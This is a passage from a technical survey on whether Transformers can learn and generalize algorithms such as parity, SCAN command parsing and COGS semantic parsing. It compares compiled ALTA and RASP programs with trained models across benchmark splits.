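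The theorem describes the loss landscape but not the path training takes through it. It holds only for fixed-depth encoders, in the limit of long inputs. It does not apply to a network that takes more steps on longer inputs. Nor does it apply to a decoder that writes the running parity after each symbol, because each step then depends on only a few bits.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use sharpness to turn a construction into a bound on test error. Their hand-built network averages the relevant bits and looks up the parity of the count in its feed-forward layer. They assume that training finds a solution that fits the data, is no sharper than this network, and has no larger weights. The resulting bound is useful for functions built from parities of a few bits, but for the parity of a whole string it grows exponentially with length,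 or linearly if intermediate steps are used. In their experiments, the trained networks had weights and sharpness roughly 100 times lower than the construction's. This supports the assumption, but it also means the trained networks were not copies of the construction.

### Three programs for parity

Shaw and colleagues wrote three ALTA programs for parity. Two apply XOR one position at a time, and the third counts the 1s.

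The sequential program with absolute positions stores two main variables at each position. "Parity" starts as the input bit, and "done" starts as yes at the first position and no elsewhere. In every layer, two attention heads fetch the values of both variables from the position to the left, using a stored index like the one in the worked example of the previous section. The feed-forward layer then applies one instruction: if this position is not done and its left neighbour is, replace "parity" with the XOR of the two parities and set "done" to yes. On the input 101 this gives:

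| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | parity 1, done | parity 0, not done | parity 1, not done |
| After layer 1 | parity 1, done | parity 1, done | parity 1, not done |
| After layer 2 | parity 1, done | parity 1, done | parity 0, done |

In layer 1, position 2 has a finished neighbour and computes 1 XOR 0 = 1. Position 3 waits because its neighbour was not done when the layer began. In layer 2, it computes 1 XOR 1 = 0. All positions are now done, so the program halts, and the last position holds the parity of the whole string, which is even. Without the "done" variable, position 3 would have combined its bit with its neighbour's raw input in layer 1.

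Seven if-then rules are enough for this instruction. Two of them flip "parity" when the neighbour's parity is 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 0. No rule is needed when the neighbour's parity is 0, because XOR with 0 changes nothing. One rule sets "done" to yes, and the other four clear the fetched values.

The sequential program with relative positions applies the same instruction, but its heads always attend one position to the left and need no index. A start token, which is done from the beginning, triggers the chain. The compiled network tracks only four binary variables at each position.

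The Sum + Modulo program needs only one layer. It uses the counting method from the previous section, in which a head attends equally to the start token and every 1 and outputs 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of 1s. The feed-forward layer converts this output to k and looks up whether k is odd. For 101, the head outputs 1/3, so k is 2 and the parity is even.

| | Sequential (absolute) | Sequential (relative) | Sum + Modulo |
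|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | one per bit after the first | about one per bit | one |
| Position information | an index for every position | "one place to the left" | none |
| What must grow for longer inputs | layers and position table | layers | rules, to cover more possible counts |

None of the three contradicts the impossibility results, because each increases a quantity that those proofs hold fixed. The sequential programs use more layers as the input gets longer, and Sum + Modulo uses a larger feed-forward layer. The relative program keeps the same weights for every length. Chiang and Cholak's network also has fixed weights, apart from its position code, and needs only two layers, but its numerical precision must increase with input length.

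### Trace supervision and minimal programs

End-to-end training gives a model only inputs and final answers. If the model fails, there are many possible reasons, and Shaw and colleagues developed two tools to narrow them down.

The first, trace supervision, runs a program on every training string and records all the variables before and after each feed-forward step. It then trains a feed-forward network to reproduce the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs, and takes all the other weights from the compiler. This is much easier than end-to-end training, because the attention heads and embeddings are already correct and the network is given the right output at every step. If a model still fails on new strings, the training data probably left part of the program undetermined.

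The second tool, the minimal program, can reveal such gaps without training a model. A set of rules is minimal with respect to a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change the program's output on some training input. For example, if no training string has more than 20 ones, Sum + Modulo's rules for 21 or more ones never apply, so the minimal version lacks them. In practice, Shaw and colleagues delete the rules that never apply in training and reset the starting values for positions that never occur. They assume the remaining rules have no unnecessary conditions.

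Two theorems connect minimality to the weights. They concern a loss with two parts:

L(θ) = Σ |f(θ, z) − f(θ̂, z)| + α · (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

Here θ stands for the weights of the feed-forward layer, θ̂ for the compiled weights, and f for the layer's output. The first sum runs over every vector z that the layer receives while the program processes the training set. The second part penalizes large weights, with a strength α between 0 and 1. The theorems are:

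- If the rules are not minimal with respect to the training set, the compiled weights are not a strict coordinate-wise local optimum of this loss.
- If the rules are minimal, the compiled weights are a strict coordinate-wise local optimum.

"Strict coordinate-wise local optimum" means that any small change to a single weight, with all the others held fixed, makes the loss larger.

The first theorem follows from the same problem as the missing row in the truth table. If a rule never applies in training, its hidden unit is always 0, so its output weights don't affect the first part of the loss. But the penalty still depends on them, so shrinking one of them towards zero reduces the loss. A superfluous condition is a similar case.

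For the second theorem, suppose a rule does apply somewhere in training. Changing one of its output weights by a small amount ε increases the error by at least |ε| and reduces the penalty by at most α|ε|, so the loss goes up because α is less than 1. For a bias, the proof uses two training cases. In one, all the rule's conditions hold, so lowering the bias weakens a unit that should output 1. In the other, all but one hold, so raising the bias switches on a unit that should output 0. Minimality guarantees that both cases occur, because otherwise we could remove the rule or one of its conditions.

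A local optimum of this kind is a weak guarantee, because changing two weights at once might still reduce the loss. The function x² + y² − 3xy, for example, rises from the point (0, 0) if either x or y changes alone, but falls if both increase together. Other optima may also exist, including better ones, and the theorems don't imply that training from random weights will reach the compiled solution. They cover only the feed-forward layer under trace supervision, and Shaw and colleagues leave end-to-end training to future work. Their experiments also used squared error instead of the absolute error in the theorems. The minimal program is therefore best seen as a prediction, testable by experiment, about what the training data determine.

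### Training on 20 bits and testing on 40

The training set for these experiments contained strings of up to 20 bits, with roughly equal numbers of examples for each number of 1s. The main test used strings of 21 to 40 bits. All three compiled programs got every string right, but their minimal versions did not:

- Sequential (absolute) fails on all lengths beyond 20, because its starting values for those positions are missing.
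- Sum + Modulo still works on longer strings if they have at most 20 ones, and fails if they have more.
- Sequential (relative) works at every length. The strings 10 and 11 are enough to trigger all seven of its rules, so longer strings involve nothing new.

Models trained with trace supervision matched these predictions. The end-to-end models did not learn to generalize as the relative program does. The table gives accuracy on three groups of strings, with ranges for the end-to-end models because each type had four variants.

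| | Up to 20 bits | 21 to 40 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace supervision, Sequential (relative) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace supervision, Sequential (absolute) | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Trace supervision, Sum + Modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| End-to-end, relative positions | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| End-to-end, absolute positions | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |

The absolute program fails under trace supervision because its feed-forward network receives a separate coordinate for each position, and no training string activates the coordinates for positions beyond 20. Shaw and colleagues added a little random noise to the network's inputs, but noise carries no information about what the network should do at those positions, so the weights that read these coordinates get no useful signal. The relative program has no position-specific coordinates, so it generalizes with the same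 amount of supervision.

The end-to-end variants had 8 or 40 layers, with or without weight sharing across layers. Shaw and colleagues point out that a model with shared weights and enough layers could in principle have learned the relative sequential program. The 40-layer variant with shared weights and relative positions had enough layers for every test string, yet it scored 54% on the longer ones, so a lack of expressivity cannot explain its failure.

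Shaw and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end models behaved like the minimal version of Sum + Modulo. The best evidence comes from sorting the test strings by their number of 1s. Models with relative positions generalized to some longer strings, but only those whose number of 1s had occurred in training. Above a count of about 20, they gave the same answer for every string. That answer is correct for every other count, so accuracy alternates between 0% and 100% and averages about 50%. The models had learned a shortcut that links particular counts to answers and doesn't cover larger counts such as 25.

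The match is looser than this summary suggests. If the trace-supervised Sum + Modulo model got every familiar count right, its scores imply that about 56% of the longer strings had at most 20 ones. In that case, the end-to-end models with relative positions got only about 58% to 75% of those strings right, whereas the minimal program gets all of them right. Their counting evidently became less reliable as strings grew longer. The models with absolute positions were at chance on longer strings whatever the count, which is consistent with both a counting method with untrained position vectors and the absolute sequential program. All of this evidence comes from outputs, so it does not establish that any of the models counts the way Sum + Modulo does.

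### Few rules or few layers

The minimal relative program has 7 rules and generalizes perfectly, while the minimal Sum + Modulo program has 31 and does not, yet the trained models behaved more like Sum + Modulo. This goes against the common idea that training favours simple solutions, if simplicity is measured by the number of rules, which is a natural choice here. Shaw and colleagues infer that, at least in this setting, Transformers have no built-in bias toward programs with few ALTA rules. They note that the behaviour instead fits the program with the fewest layers.

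Rule counts depend on the language, however. ALTA needs separate rules for different counts because it divides numbers into a fixed list of values. In RASP, "modulo 2" is a single operation, so Sum + Modulo is a very short program. A preference for short RASP programs would then predict the counting method, but it would also wrongly predict that the method extends to any number of 1s. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* excluded this program on intuitive grounds, and minimality supplies a reason: no finite training set exercises the whole modulo table. (C-RASP, the counting language used in proofs about length generalization, cannot express parity at all.)

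It is plausible that training favors solutions that use few layers. On a long random string, a sequential computation that stops halfway does not help predict the answer, because the parity of the first ten bits gives no information about the parity of all twenty. A table of counts can improve one entry at a time, and the balanced training set included examples for every entry. But a partly learned sequential method does help on short strings, and the experiment did not separate depth from the other differences between the two programs. One comparison on one task is only suggestive evidence that training favors shallow solutions.

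If training does not favour the relative program by itself, a different objective might. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested an objective that rewards a short description, measured as the number of bits needed to specify the weights plus the number needed to correct the model's predictions on the training set. They compared an ALTA-compiled parity solution with networks trained from random weights:

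| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to specify the weights | Accuracy on training set | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | standard | not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | short description | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | short description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

By this measure, the compiled solution is more than 3,000 times shorter than the one that training found, so the training data and the objective together strongly favour the solution that generalizes. Training still did not find it, which means the failure in this case lay in the search. The same difficulty appeared in a much simpler test, in which a two-layer feed-forward network only had to copy its input. From random weights, training again ended with a much longer description than the hand-set solution. Shaw and colleagues suggest this may be because the hand-set weights cluster tightly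 around several distinct values and so can be specified in fewer bits, whereas training produced a distribution with only one peak.

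## SCAN: a command parser compiled into a Transformer

Parity repeats a single operation, whereas SCAN, a dataset of navigation commands, requires a model to combine many rules. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced it to test whether neural networks can apply familiar words in unfamiliar combinations. Every command translates into exactly one sequence of actions:

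| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| run after walk | WALK RUN |

The dataset uses 13 words and six actions. Its grammar has no recursion, so it generates a finite number of commands (20,910), none longer than nine words.

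### Splits by word, by length and by combination

Recurrent networks, the standard architecture for such tasks at the time, did well when Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets. The best one trained on 80% of the commands and got 99.8% of the rest right. The networks failed when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands.

In the "jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only as a command by itself, along with all the commands for the other verbs. The test set contains commands such as "jump twice", and the best network scored 1.2% on it. One network had not learned to encode "jump" as the same kind of word as the other verbs. Its internal encoding of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk" (similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, where 1 is the maximum), but the nearest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

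The length split trains on the 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions and tests on the other 3,920, which take 24 to 48. One test command, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", takes 25 actions, 16 for the first half and nine for the second. The training set contains both halves, but never together. The best network scored 20.8%. When Lake and Baroni forced it to produce outputs of the correct length, its score rose to 60.2%, so stopping too early explained only part of the failure.

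*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) proposed a more general kind of split, based on maximum compound divergence (MCD). The paper calls individual grammar rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. An MCD split keeps the atoms about equally common in training and test while making the compounds as different as possible. For example, the training set might contain "jump left twice" and "walk around right thrice", and the test set "jump left thrice" and "walk around right twice". Both sets use the same words equally often but attach "twice" and "thrice" to different phrases.

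If compound k makes up a share pₖ of the compounds in training and qₖ of those in the test set, the divergence is

1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9.

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, a compound counts as largely familiar even if it is rare in training. A compound that makes up half the test set but only 1% of training contributes 0.34 to the sum, compared with 0.5 if the shares matched. The MCD splits of SCAN have a divergence of about 0.73, against 0.05 for a random split. Transformers scored 100% on random splits and 1.1% on the MCD splits.

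### Parsing "jump twice and walk"

Shaw and colleagues wrote an ALTA program that first works out the structure of a command and then writes the actions. It treats the task as translation with a grammar of paired rules, a formalism from the earlier paper *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020). Each rule has an input side and an output side, and the symbol NT stands for any complete phrase. Four rules are enough for "jump twice and walk":

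| Input side | Output side |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| walk | WALK |
| NT twice | NT NT |
| NT₁ and NT₂ | NT₁ NT₂ |

The first stage is a shift-reduce parse, a standard method for analysing programming languages. It keeps a stack, which is a list where items are added and removed at one end. A shift moves the next word of the command onto the stack. A reduce finds a rule whose input side matches the top of the stack, replaces the matching symbols with NT and records the rule. The program performs one shift or reduce per layer.

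| Layer | Action | Stack | Rule recorded | Words left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shift | jump | | twice and walk |
| 2 | reduce | NT | jump | twice and walk |
| 3 | shift | NT twice | | and walk |
| 4 | reduce | NT | NT twice | and walk |
| 5 | shift | NT and | | walk |
| 6 | shift | NT and walk | | |
| 7 | reduce | NT and NT | walk | |
| 8 | reduce | NT | NT and NT | |

Before each action, the program checks the top three symbols on the stack and the next word of the command. The next word matters in a command such as "jump and walk twice", where "twice" applies only to "walk". Reducing "NT and NT" before shifting "twice" would repeat "jump" as well.

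The recorded rules form a tree. The last one, "NT and NT", is the root, and its two branches are "NT twice" (with "jump" below it) and "walk". The second stage traverses the tree from the root and writes the output side of each rule. The rule for "and" outputs the left branch followed by the right. On the left, "NT twice" outputs its phrase two times, which gives JUMP JUMP, and the right branch adds WALK. The paper prints the code for the parser but not for the traversal, which is in the published software, so this description covers what the traversal computes but not its individual layers.

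### Storing a stack and a tree across token positions

A Transformer has no separate memory for a stack or a tree, so Shaw and colleagues add "memory" tokens to the input, and the program uses their positions as storage cells. Each position has a variable for one stack symbol and another for one recorded rule. Other variables are pointers to the next free stack cell, the top three stack cells, the next free tree cell and the next input word. Every position stores an identical copy of these pointers.

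The Transformer reads from memory with the same kind of attention head that fetched the previous token in the earlier example. The query is a pointer, the key is the position's index and the value is the symbol stored there. Four heads copy the next input word and the top three stack symbols to every position. To write to memory, all positions apply the same rules, but a position changes its stored symbol only if its index matches the place where the new symbol belongs.

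Suppose the stack starts at position 10 and the tree at position 20. After layer 3, position 10 holds NT, position 11 holds "twice", and the next free stack cell is 12. The rule "NT twice" has two symbols on its input side, so in layer 4 the program writes NT at position 12 − 2 = 10 and moves the pointer back to 11. It can leave "twice" at position 11 because that cell is now outside the stack and the next shift overwrites it with "and". In the same layer, the program records the rule at position 21, next to "jump" at position 20.

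The tree cells end up holding "jump", "NT twice", "walk" and "NT and NT", in that order. Each rule has a fixed number of branches, so you can recover the tree by reading the list backwards from the root, without storing links between rules.

### Size and accuracy

The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, so a full lookup table like Tracr's would be impossibly large. With ALTA's sparse rules, the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its feed-forward layer. It also has 13 attention heads.

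The network can need up to 512 layers for the longest examples, though they all share the same weights. Parsing even a nine-word command takes fewer than 20 shifts and reductions, so the traversal must account for most of these layers. Shaw and colleagues think more efficient versions probably exist. Their program gave the right answer for every command in SCAN, both in the interpreter and as compiled weights.

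Because SCAN is finite, an existence proof alone would not be very informative. A program with a separate rule for every command would also score 100%. But its minimal version, which keeps only the rules used on the training commands, would fail on every withheld command. The minimal version of the ALTA program scores 100% on the length split and the MCD splits, so every rule needed for the test commands is also used on the training commands.

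This works because a reduce step hides the details of a phrase. Once "jump" or "walk around right" has become NT, the rule for "twice" applies to it in the same way. An MCD split can withhold a combination of phrases from training, but it keeps the individual grammar rules. In the length split, the test outputs are longer than the training outputs but the test commands are not longer, since both sets include nine-word commands. Like the parity program whose minimal version failed on longer strings, the parser uses absolute positions, but the longer SCAN outputs require no rule that is missing from training.

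This result establishes the first of the four claims at the start, that suitable weights exist. It also gives some support to the second, that the data single out the function, because the data determine every part of this program that the test needs. However, they don't rule out other functions that fit the same training commands.

### Adding layers does not help trained models

The program needs many layers, so ordinary Transformers may fail because they are too shallow. To test this, Shaw and colleagues trained encoder-decoder Transformers end to end with up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers. The table gives test accuracy for models with shared weights and relative positions in the encoder.

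| Layers in each half | 2 | 6 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length split | 11% | 10% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| MCD split 1 | 5% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| MCD split 2 | 9% | 13% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| MCD split 3 | 12% | 12% | 6% | 5% | 7% | 2% | 3% |

No configuration scored above 13% on the test set, including those with absolute positions or separate weights for each layer. Memory limits kept the models with separate weights to 64 layers in each half. Test accuracy tended to fall slightly as the models got deeper. All the models fit the training set, even those with two layers in each half, so some shallow computation produces the right outputs for the training commands but not for the test commands.

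The deepest models had as many layers in total as the program needs, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain why they failed. Missing rules are also an unlikely explanation, because the minimal program's success shows that the training data contained all the necessary ones.

Layer size could still be a factor. The trained models had 512 hidden units and eight heads per layer, while the compiled network has nearly 2,000 hidden units and 13 heads. The description of the training runs also doesn't mention memory tokens, which the program needs for its stack and tree. The construction therefore proves that a similar class of Transformers can express the solution, but not that these exact models could. A smaller network might still be able to, since compiled weights are rarely compact.

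Shaw and colleagues suspect that training is biased towards algorithms that need few layers, as their parity results also suggested. Even without such a bias, gradient descent might be unable to find the long sequential solution, because the final actions provide little guidance about the intermediate steps. Trace supervision could help distinguish these explanations, but Shaw and colleagues used it only on parity.

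### What trained and prompted models have reached

*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee et al., 2020) collected scores for many systems, including T5, a family of Transformers pretrained on a large amount of text.

| System | "Jump" split | Length split | MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained only on SCAN | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| CGPS (2019) | 98.8% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
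| T5-base | 99.5% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| T5-11B, the largest T5 | 98.3% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| LANE (2020) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rule synthesis (2020) | 100% | 100% | not reported |

Pretraining nearly solved the "jump" split but not the others. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining places similar words close together in the model's internal space, so the model can more easily substitute one verb for another. That would fix the isolation of "jump" that Lake and Baroni observed, but it would not teach a model to build longer commands.

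CGPS, a recurrent network, processes the meaning of individual words separately from the structure of the command. This design helps on the "jump" split, for reasons that *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) formalizes, but not on the MCD splits. Data augmentation has a similar limitation. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) notes that GECA, which creates new training examples by swapping fragments of existing ones, reaches 82% accuracy on the "jump" split but less than 52% on MCD splits.

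LANE solved all of these splits without task-specific extra resources, so the failure of ordinary Transformers does not mean that SCAN's rules are unlearnable. One module finds expressions containing variables, another translates them, and both are trained by reinforcement learning on progressively harder commands. Replacing a solved phrase with a variable is much like a reduce step, so LANE's architecture supplies part of the structure that an ordinary Transformer would have to discover. The rule-synthesis system needs more help, because it first trains on other grammars that resemble SCAN's.

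Later successes also relied on built-in structure. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* (2021) reports good results from a model that learns grammar rules, but also reports that constraints on those rules were crucial. Shaw and colleagues list least-to-most prompting (2023) as a successful method, in which a language model breaks a problem into simpler parts and solves them in order. They classify it as another form of symbolic decomposition. As of 2024, they knew of no Transformer that reliably solved the length and MCD splits without such a decomposition or training data from a symbolic system.

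MIRAGE, from *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), scored 99.6% on the full dataset and at least nearly as well on every split tested. It trained on randomly generated grammars and used a library of SCAN patterns, or schemas, at test time. Giving the same library to an ordinary Transformer lowered its accuracy on some splits and raised it only slightly on the length split. The right rules were therefore not enough without training in how to use them. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) also gave a Transformer reusable patterns, and reported 47.8% accuracy on the "jump" split and 20.4% on a split that withholds "around right".

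Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization, so a high score is not necessarily evidence of it. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses how hard it is to infer a model's internal representations from its behaviour on the task. A compiled parser and a trained model with the same score may therefore work quite differently.

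Recent work has returned to changing how more ordinary models are trained. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, rewarding correct outputs worked better on the length split than supervised training, but accuracy still declined once outputs exceeded 26 actions. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) instead makes the training data more varied by adding new constructions of the same grammatical type as the withheld one. Its experiments use extended versions of SCAN, so they do not show whether greater variety would solve the original length and MCD splits.

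## COGS: flat rules that parse sentences trained models get wrong

SCAN's commands use only 13 words. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, brought the same kind of test closer to English. A model reads a sentence and writes its logical form, a formula that spells out who did what to whom. For "A cat smiled", the correct output is

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

This means that x₁ is a cat and that x₂ is an act of smiling by x₁. Each variable's number is the position of its word in the sentence, counting from 0. An asterisk before a noun stands for "the". A verb can have an agent (the one acting), a theme (the thing acted on) and a recipient.

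The training set contains 24,155 examples. A separate generalization set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 splits, and each split tests one kind of novelty. Eighteen of the splits are lexical, which means that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but in a place where the model has never seen it. One of these splits is the "hedgehog" test mentioned earlier, which moves a noun from subject to object. The other three splits are structural, because the structure of the sentence is itself new:

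- Object to subject: prepositional phrases modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), but they modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned").
- Prepositional recursion: phrases are nested up to depth 2 in training and from depth 3 to 12 in the test ("the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor").
- Clause recursion: the same depths apply to clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced").

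Kim and Linzen's two-layer Transformer scored 96% on ordinary test sentences and 35% on the generalization set. It scored zero, to two decimal places, on each structural split. A model with about five times as many parameters did no better. Giving the models 100 training examples of each new word instead of one raised the overall score to 63% but left the structural scores at zero.

Other researchers soon improved the lexical scores. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists results for nine systems, several with lexical scores above 90%, but all nine scored 0% on the object-to-subject split, including versions of T5 and BART pretrained on large amounts of text. Petty and colleagues tried deeper models, with up to 32 layers, and found no improvement on the structural splits, according to *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence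 Processing* (Bruns, 2025).

### How much of the failure comes from the output format

COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference string exactly. Wu and colleagues argue that this requirement and the way COGS numbers its variables explain much of trained models' failure. More deeply nested sentences are also longer, so their logical forms contain position numbers that never occur in training, and the model's vectors for those numbers are still random.

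To separate length from depth, they joined existing training sentences and renumbered the variables, which added long examples but no deeper nesting. Models trained on this data did far better on both recursion splits than any published system had. Kim and Linzen's error analysis also points to length, since models ended their output too early in 90% of the errors on these splits.

The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, keeps the meanings but changes their written form. "A girl painted the boy" becomes

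girl(1); \* boy(4); paint(2) AND agent(2, 1) AND theme(2, 4)

The ReCOGS scoring rule, semantic exact match, ignores the order of the terms and the choice of variable numbers. An answer is correct if its variables can be renamed one-for-one to give the reference. For example, table(46) AND sturdy(46) matches table(1) AND sturdy(1), but table(46) AND sturdy(7) does not, because its two variables refer to different things. The main version numbers its variables at random. A variant, ReCOGS_pos, keeps the position numbers, and all of Bruns's ReCOGS results use it.

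Wu and colleagues also question whether the object-to-subject split is fair. A learner that sees prepositional phrases only in objects might reasonably infer that they cannot occur in subjects, because natural languages have many differences of this kind. As with the missing row in the truth table, the training data fit more than one rule. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that children may face an easier version of the problem. In one collection of speech to children, they found 13 prepositional phrases in the subjects of declarative sentences and more than 100 in objects.

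Changing the training data moved this score a long way. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on the original COGS format with several additions:

| Training data | Object-to-subject accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0% |
| Some objects moved to the front of the sentence | 18.6% |
| The same, with "um" inserted at random | 20.5% |
| Phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", with a new label | 24.7% |
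| The same phrases, with the label used for prepositional phrases | 82.7% |

The phrases in the last two rows modify subjects as well as objects, so they supply much of the missing evidence. The 82.7% result is also a kind of existence proof, because some weights of a small two-layer Transformer handle most of these sentences, but training on the original data does not find them.

### Nineteen patterns and a masking rule

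Bruns wrote a RASP program that translates COGS sentences into ReCOGS logical forms, and later a version for the original COGS format. The SCAN program in the previous section builds a tree by repeatedly replacing a phrase with a single symbol. Bruns's program never does this; for example, it has no rule that turns "the cake on the plate" into a larger noun phrase.

The program starts with a lookup table that tags each word with its part of speech or verb type. Some words need several tags ("liked" can fill four verb roles), so the program keeps five lists of tags side by side. The encoder then compares the tagged sentence with 19 flat patterns. For example, "Ella sold a customer a car" matches the pattern of a noun phrase, a verb like "sold", and two more noun phrases, where a noun phrase is either a name or a noun with "a" or "the". Each pattern lists the roles of its noun phrases, which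 in this example are agent, recipient, and theme.

Prepositional phrases would cause nouns to be assigned the wrong roles. In the training sentence "Isabella forwarded a box on a tree to Emma", the roles are agent, theme and recipient, but the third noun is "tree", not "Emma". Bruns therefore added a rule that masks any noun following a preposition such as "on", with or without "a" or "the" in between, when filling roles. "Emma" isn't masked because the "to" before a recipient has a separate tag. The remaining nouns, "Isabella", "box" and "Emma", then fill the three roles in order.

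The decoder uses its output so far as memory. Before writing each token of the logical form, it counts the nouns, verbs and roles it has already written and uses the counts to determine the next token.

### A sentence with a phrase inside the subject

The sentence "The baby beside a valve painted the cake" comes from the object-to-subject split. The program tags it and numbers the nouns that can fill roles:

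| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | The | baby | beside | a | valve | painted | the | cake |
| Tag | determiner | noun | preposition | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Role candidate | | 1 | | | masked | | | 2 |

The encoder finds a noun phrase before the verb and another after it. This matches the pattern for "a boy painted the girl", whose roles are agent and theme. The decoder then works in three phases:

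1. It introduces the nouns and then the verb: \* baby(1); valve(4); \* cake(7); paint(5).
2. It fills the roles. The agent is candidate 1, at position 1, and the theme is candidate 2, at position 7. This gives agent(5, 1) AND theme(5, 7).
3. It goes through the prepositions and links the noun before each one to the noun after it. Here it writes nmod.beside(1, 4), which means that the baby is beside the valve.

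The reference answer puts the "beside" term before the verb, but semantic exact match ignores the order.

The COGS grammar generates nested phrases and clauses recursively, but the program handles them with a loop. For nested phrases, the decoder repeats phase 3 once for each preposition. In "a girl on the stool on the table", it links the girl to the stool and then the stool to the table. For nested clauses, the program processes one clause at a time and masks the others.

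### Scores on COGS and ReCOGS

The table compares both versions of the program with the two-layer Transformer from Wu and colleagues, which Bruns trained 20 times from random weights. The COGS column counts exact string matches, and the other two count semantic matches.

| | Program, COGS | Program, ReCOGS_pos | Trained model, ReCOGS_pos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 99.97% | 100% | near 100% |
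| 13 of the lexical splits | 100% each | 100% each | not listed |
| The other 5 lexical splits | 99.8–99.9% | 100% each | not listed |
| Object to subject | 100% | 92.2% | 19.7% |
| Prepositional recursion | 98.4% | 100% | 40.2% |
| Clause recursion | 99.9% | 100% | 52.4% |
| All 21 splits | 99.89% | 99.63% | 88.6% |

The COGS program scored below 100% on five lexical splits. These test common nouns first seen as subjects or alone and then used as objects, names that move from object to subject, and the change between "gave Liam the cookie" and "gave the cookie to Liam" in each direction. The scores on these splits and the two recursion splits correspond to 24 errors in 21,000 sentences. The COGS training vocabulary accidentally omits two nouns that appear in 22 of the generalization sentences. The COGS program gets any sentence with an unknown word wrong, so these two nouns probably account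 for most of its errors. The ReCOGS version includes both words in its lookup table.

Bruns attributes the 92.2% to a mistake made while writing the ReCOGS version in two weeks. The COGS version scored 100% on the same split, which supports this explanation because the two versions differ only in the decoder.

If the trained model's overall score is an average over the 21 splits, the model got about 97% on the lexical splits, so its failures are concentrated in the three structural ones. Adding layers did not help with the object-to-subject split, where models with three and four layers scored 16.2% and 19.3%.

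### Removing a rule to predict errors

A construction can also suggest what a trained model has failed to learn. Bruns predicted that without the masking rule, the noun nearest the verb would replace the true agent. In "The baby beside a valve painted the cake", the model would label the valve as the agent instead of the baby. One of the trained models did make this error, writing agent(5, 4) instead of agent(5, 1).

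To test the prediction more widely, Bruns trained ten models and examined sentences with one verb and an agent to its left. The analysis covered only the 767 answers in which exactly one part of the logical form was wrong. In 765 of them, that part was the agent, and in 740 of those (97%) the model had chosen the noun nearest the verb, as predicted.

Sentences with two nested phrases are a stricter test because they contain two wrong nouns. For "A girl on the stool on the table drew a frog", the predicted wrong noun is "table", not "stool". All 22 errors of this kind matched this prediction.

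If the models lack a general way to skip prepositional phrases, they should also struggle when a phrase separates nouns that normally stand together, even after the verb. To build a new test of this, Bruns took 328 training sentences such as "Liam gave the monkey a chalk in the container" and moved the phrase to the recipient to get "Liam gave the monkey in the container a chalk." The words were all familiar and the subject had no modifier. The trained models scored 13% on average, with large differences between runs. The phrase occupies positions 4 to 6 in this sentence, as it does in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", so unfamiliar position numbers for the phrase cannot explain the difficulty.

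Bruns then added the 328 sentences to the training data, hoping that models would learn to skip phrases in general. Accuracy on the object-to-subject split was 22%, not significantly different from the original 19.7%. The models may learn about each position separately, but the result does not rule out that more indirect evidence would work. The additions made up less than 1.5% of the training set, whereas Wu and colleagues added their new phrases to 15% of the training examples and included modified subjects.

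### What the matching errors establish

The 740 errors come from a small share of the models' failures. If the ten models were about as accurate as the earlier ones, they made roughly 8,000 errors on this split, so the 767 are about a tenth of them. The rest involve other sentence types or more than one mistake. Bruns says answers with several mistakes are common and does not try to explain them.

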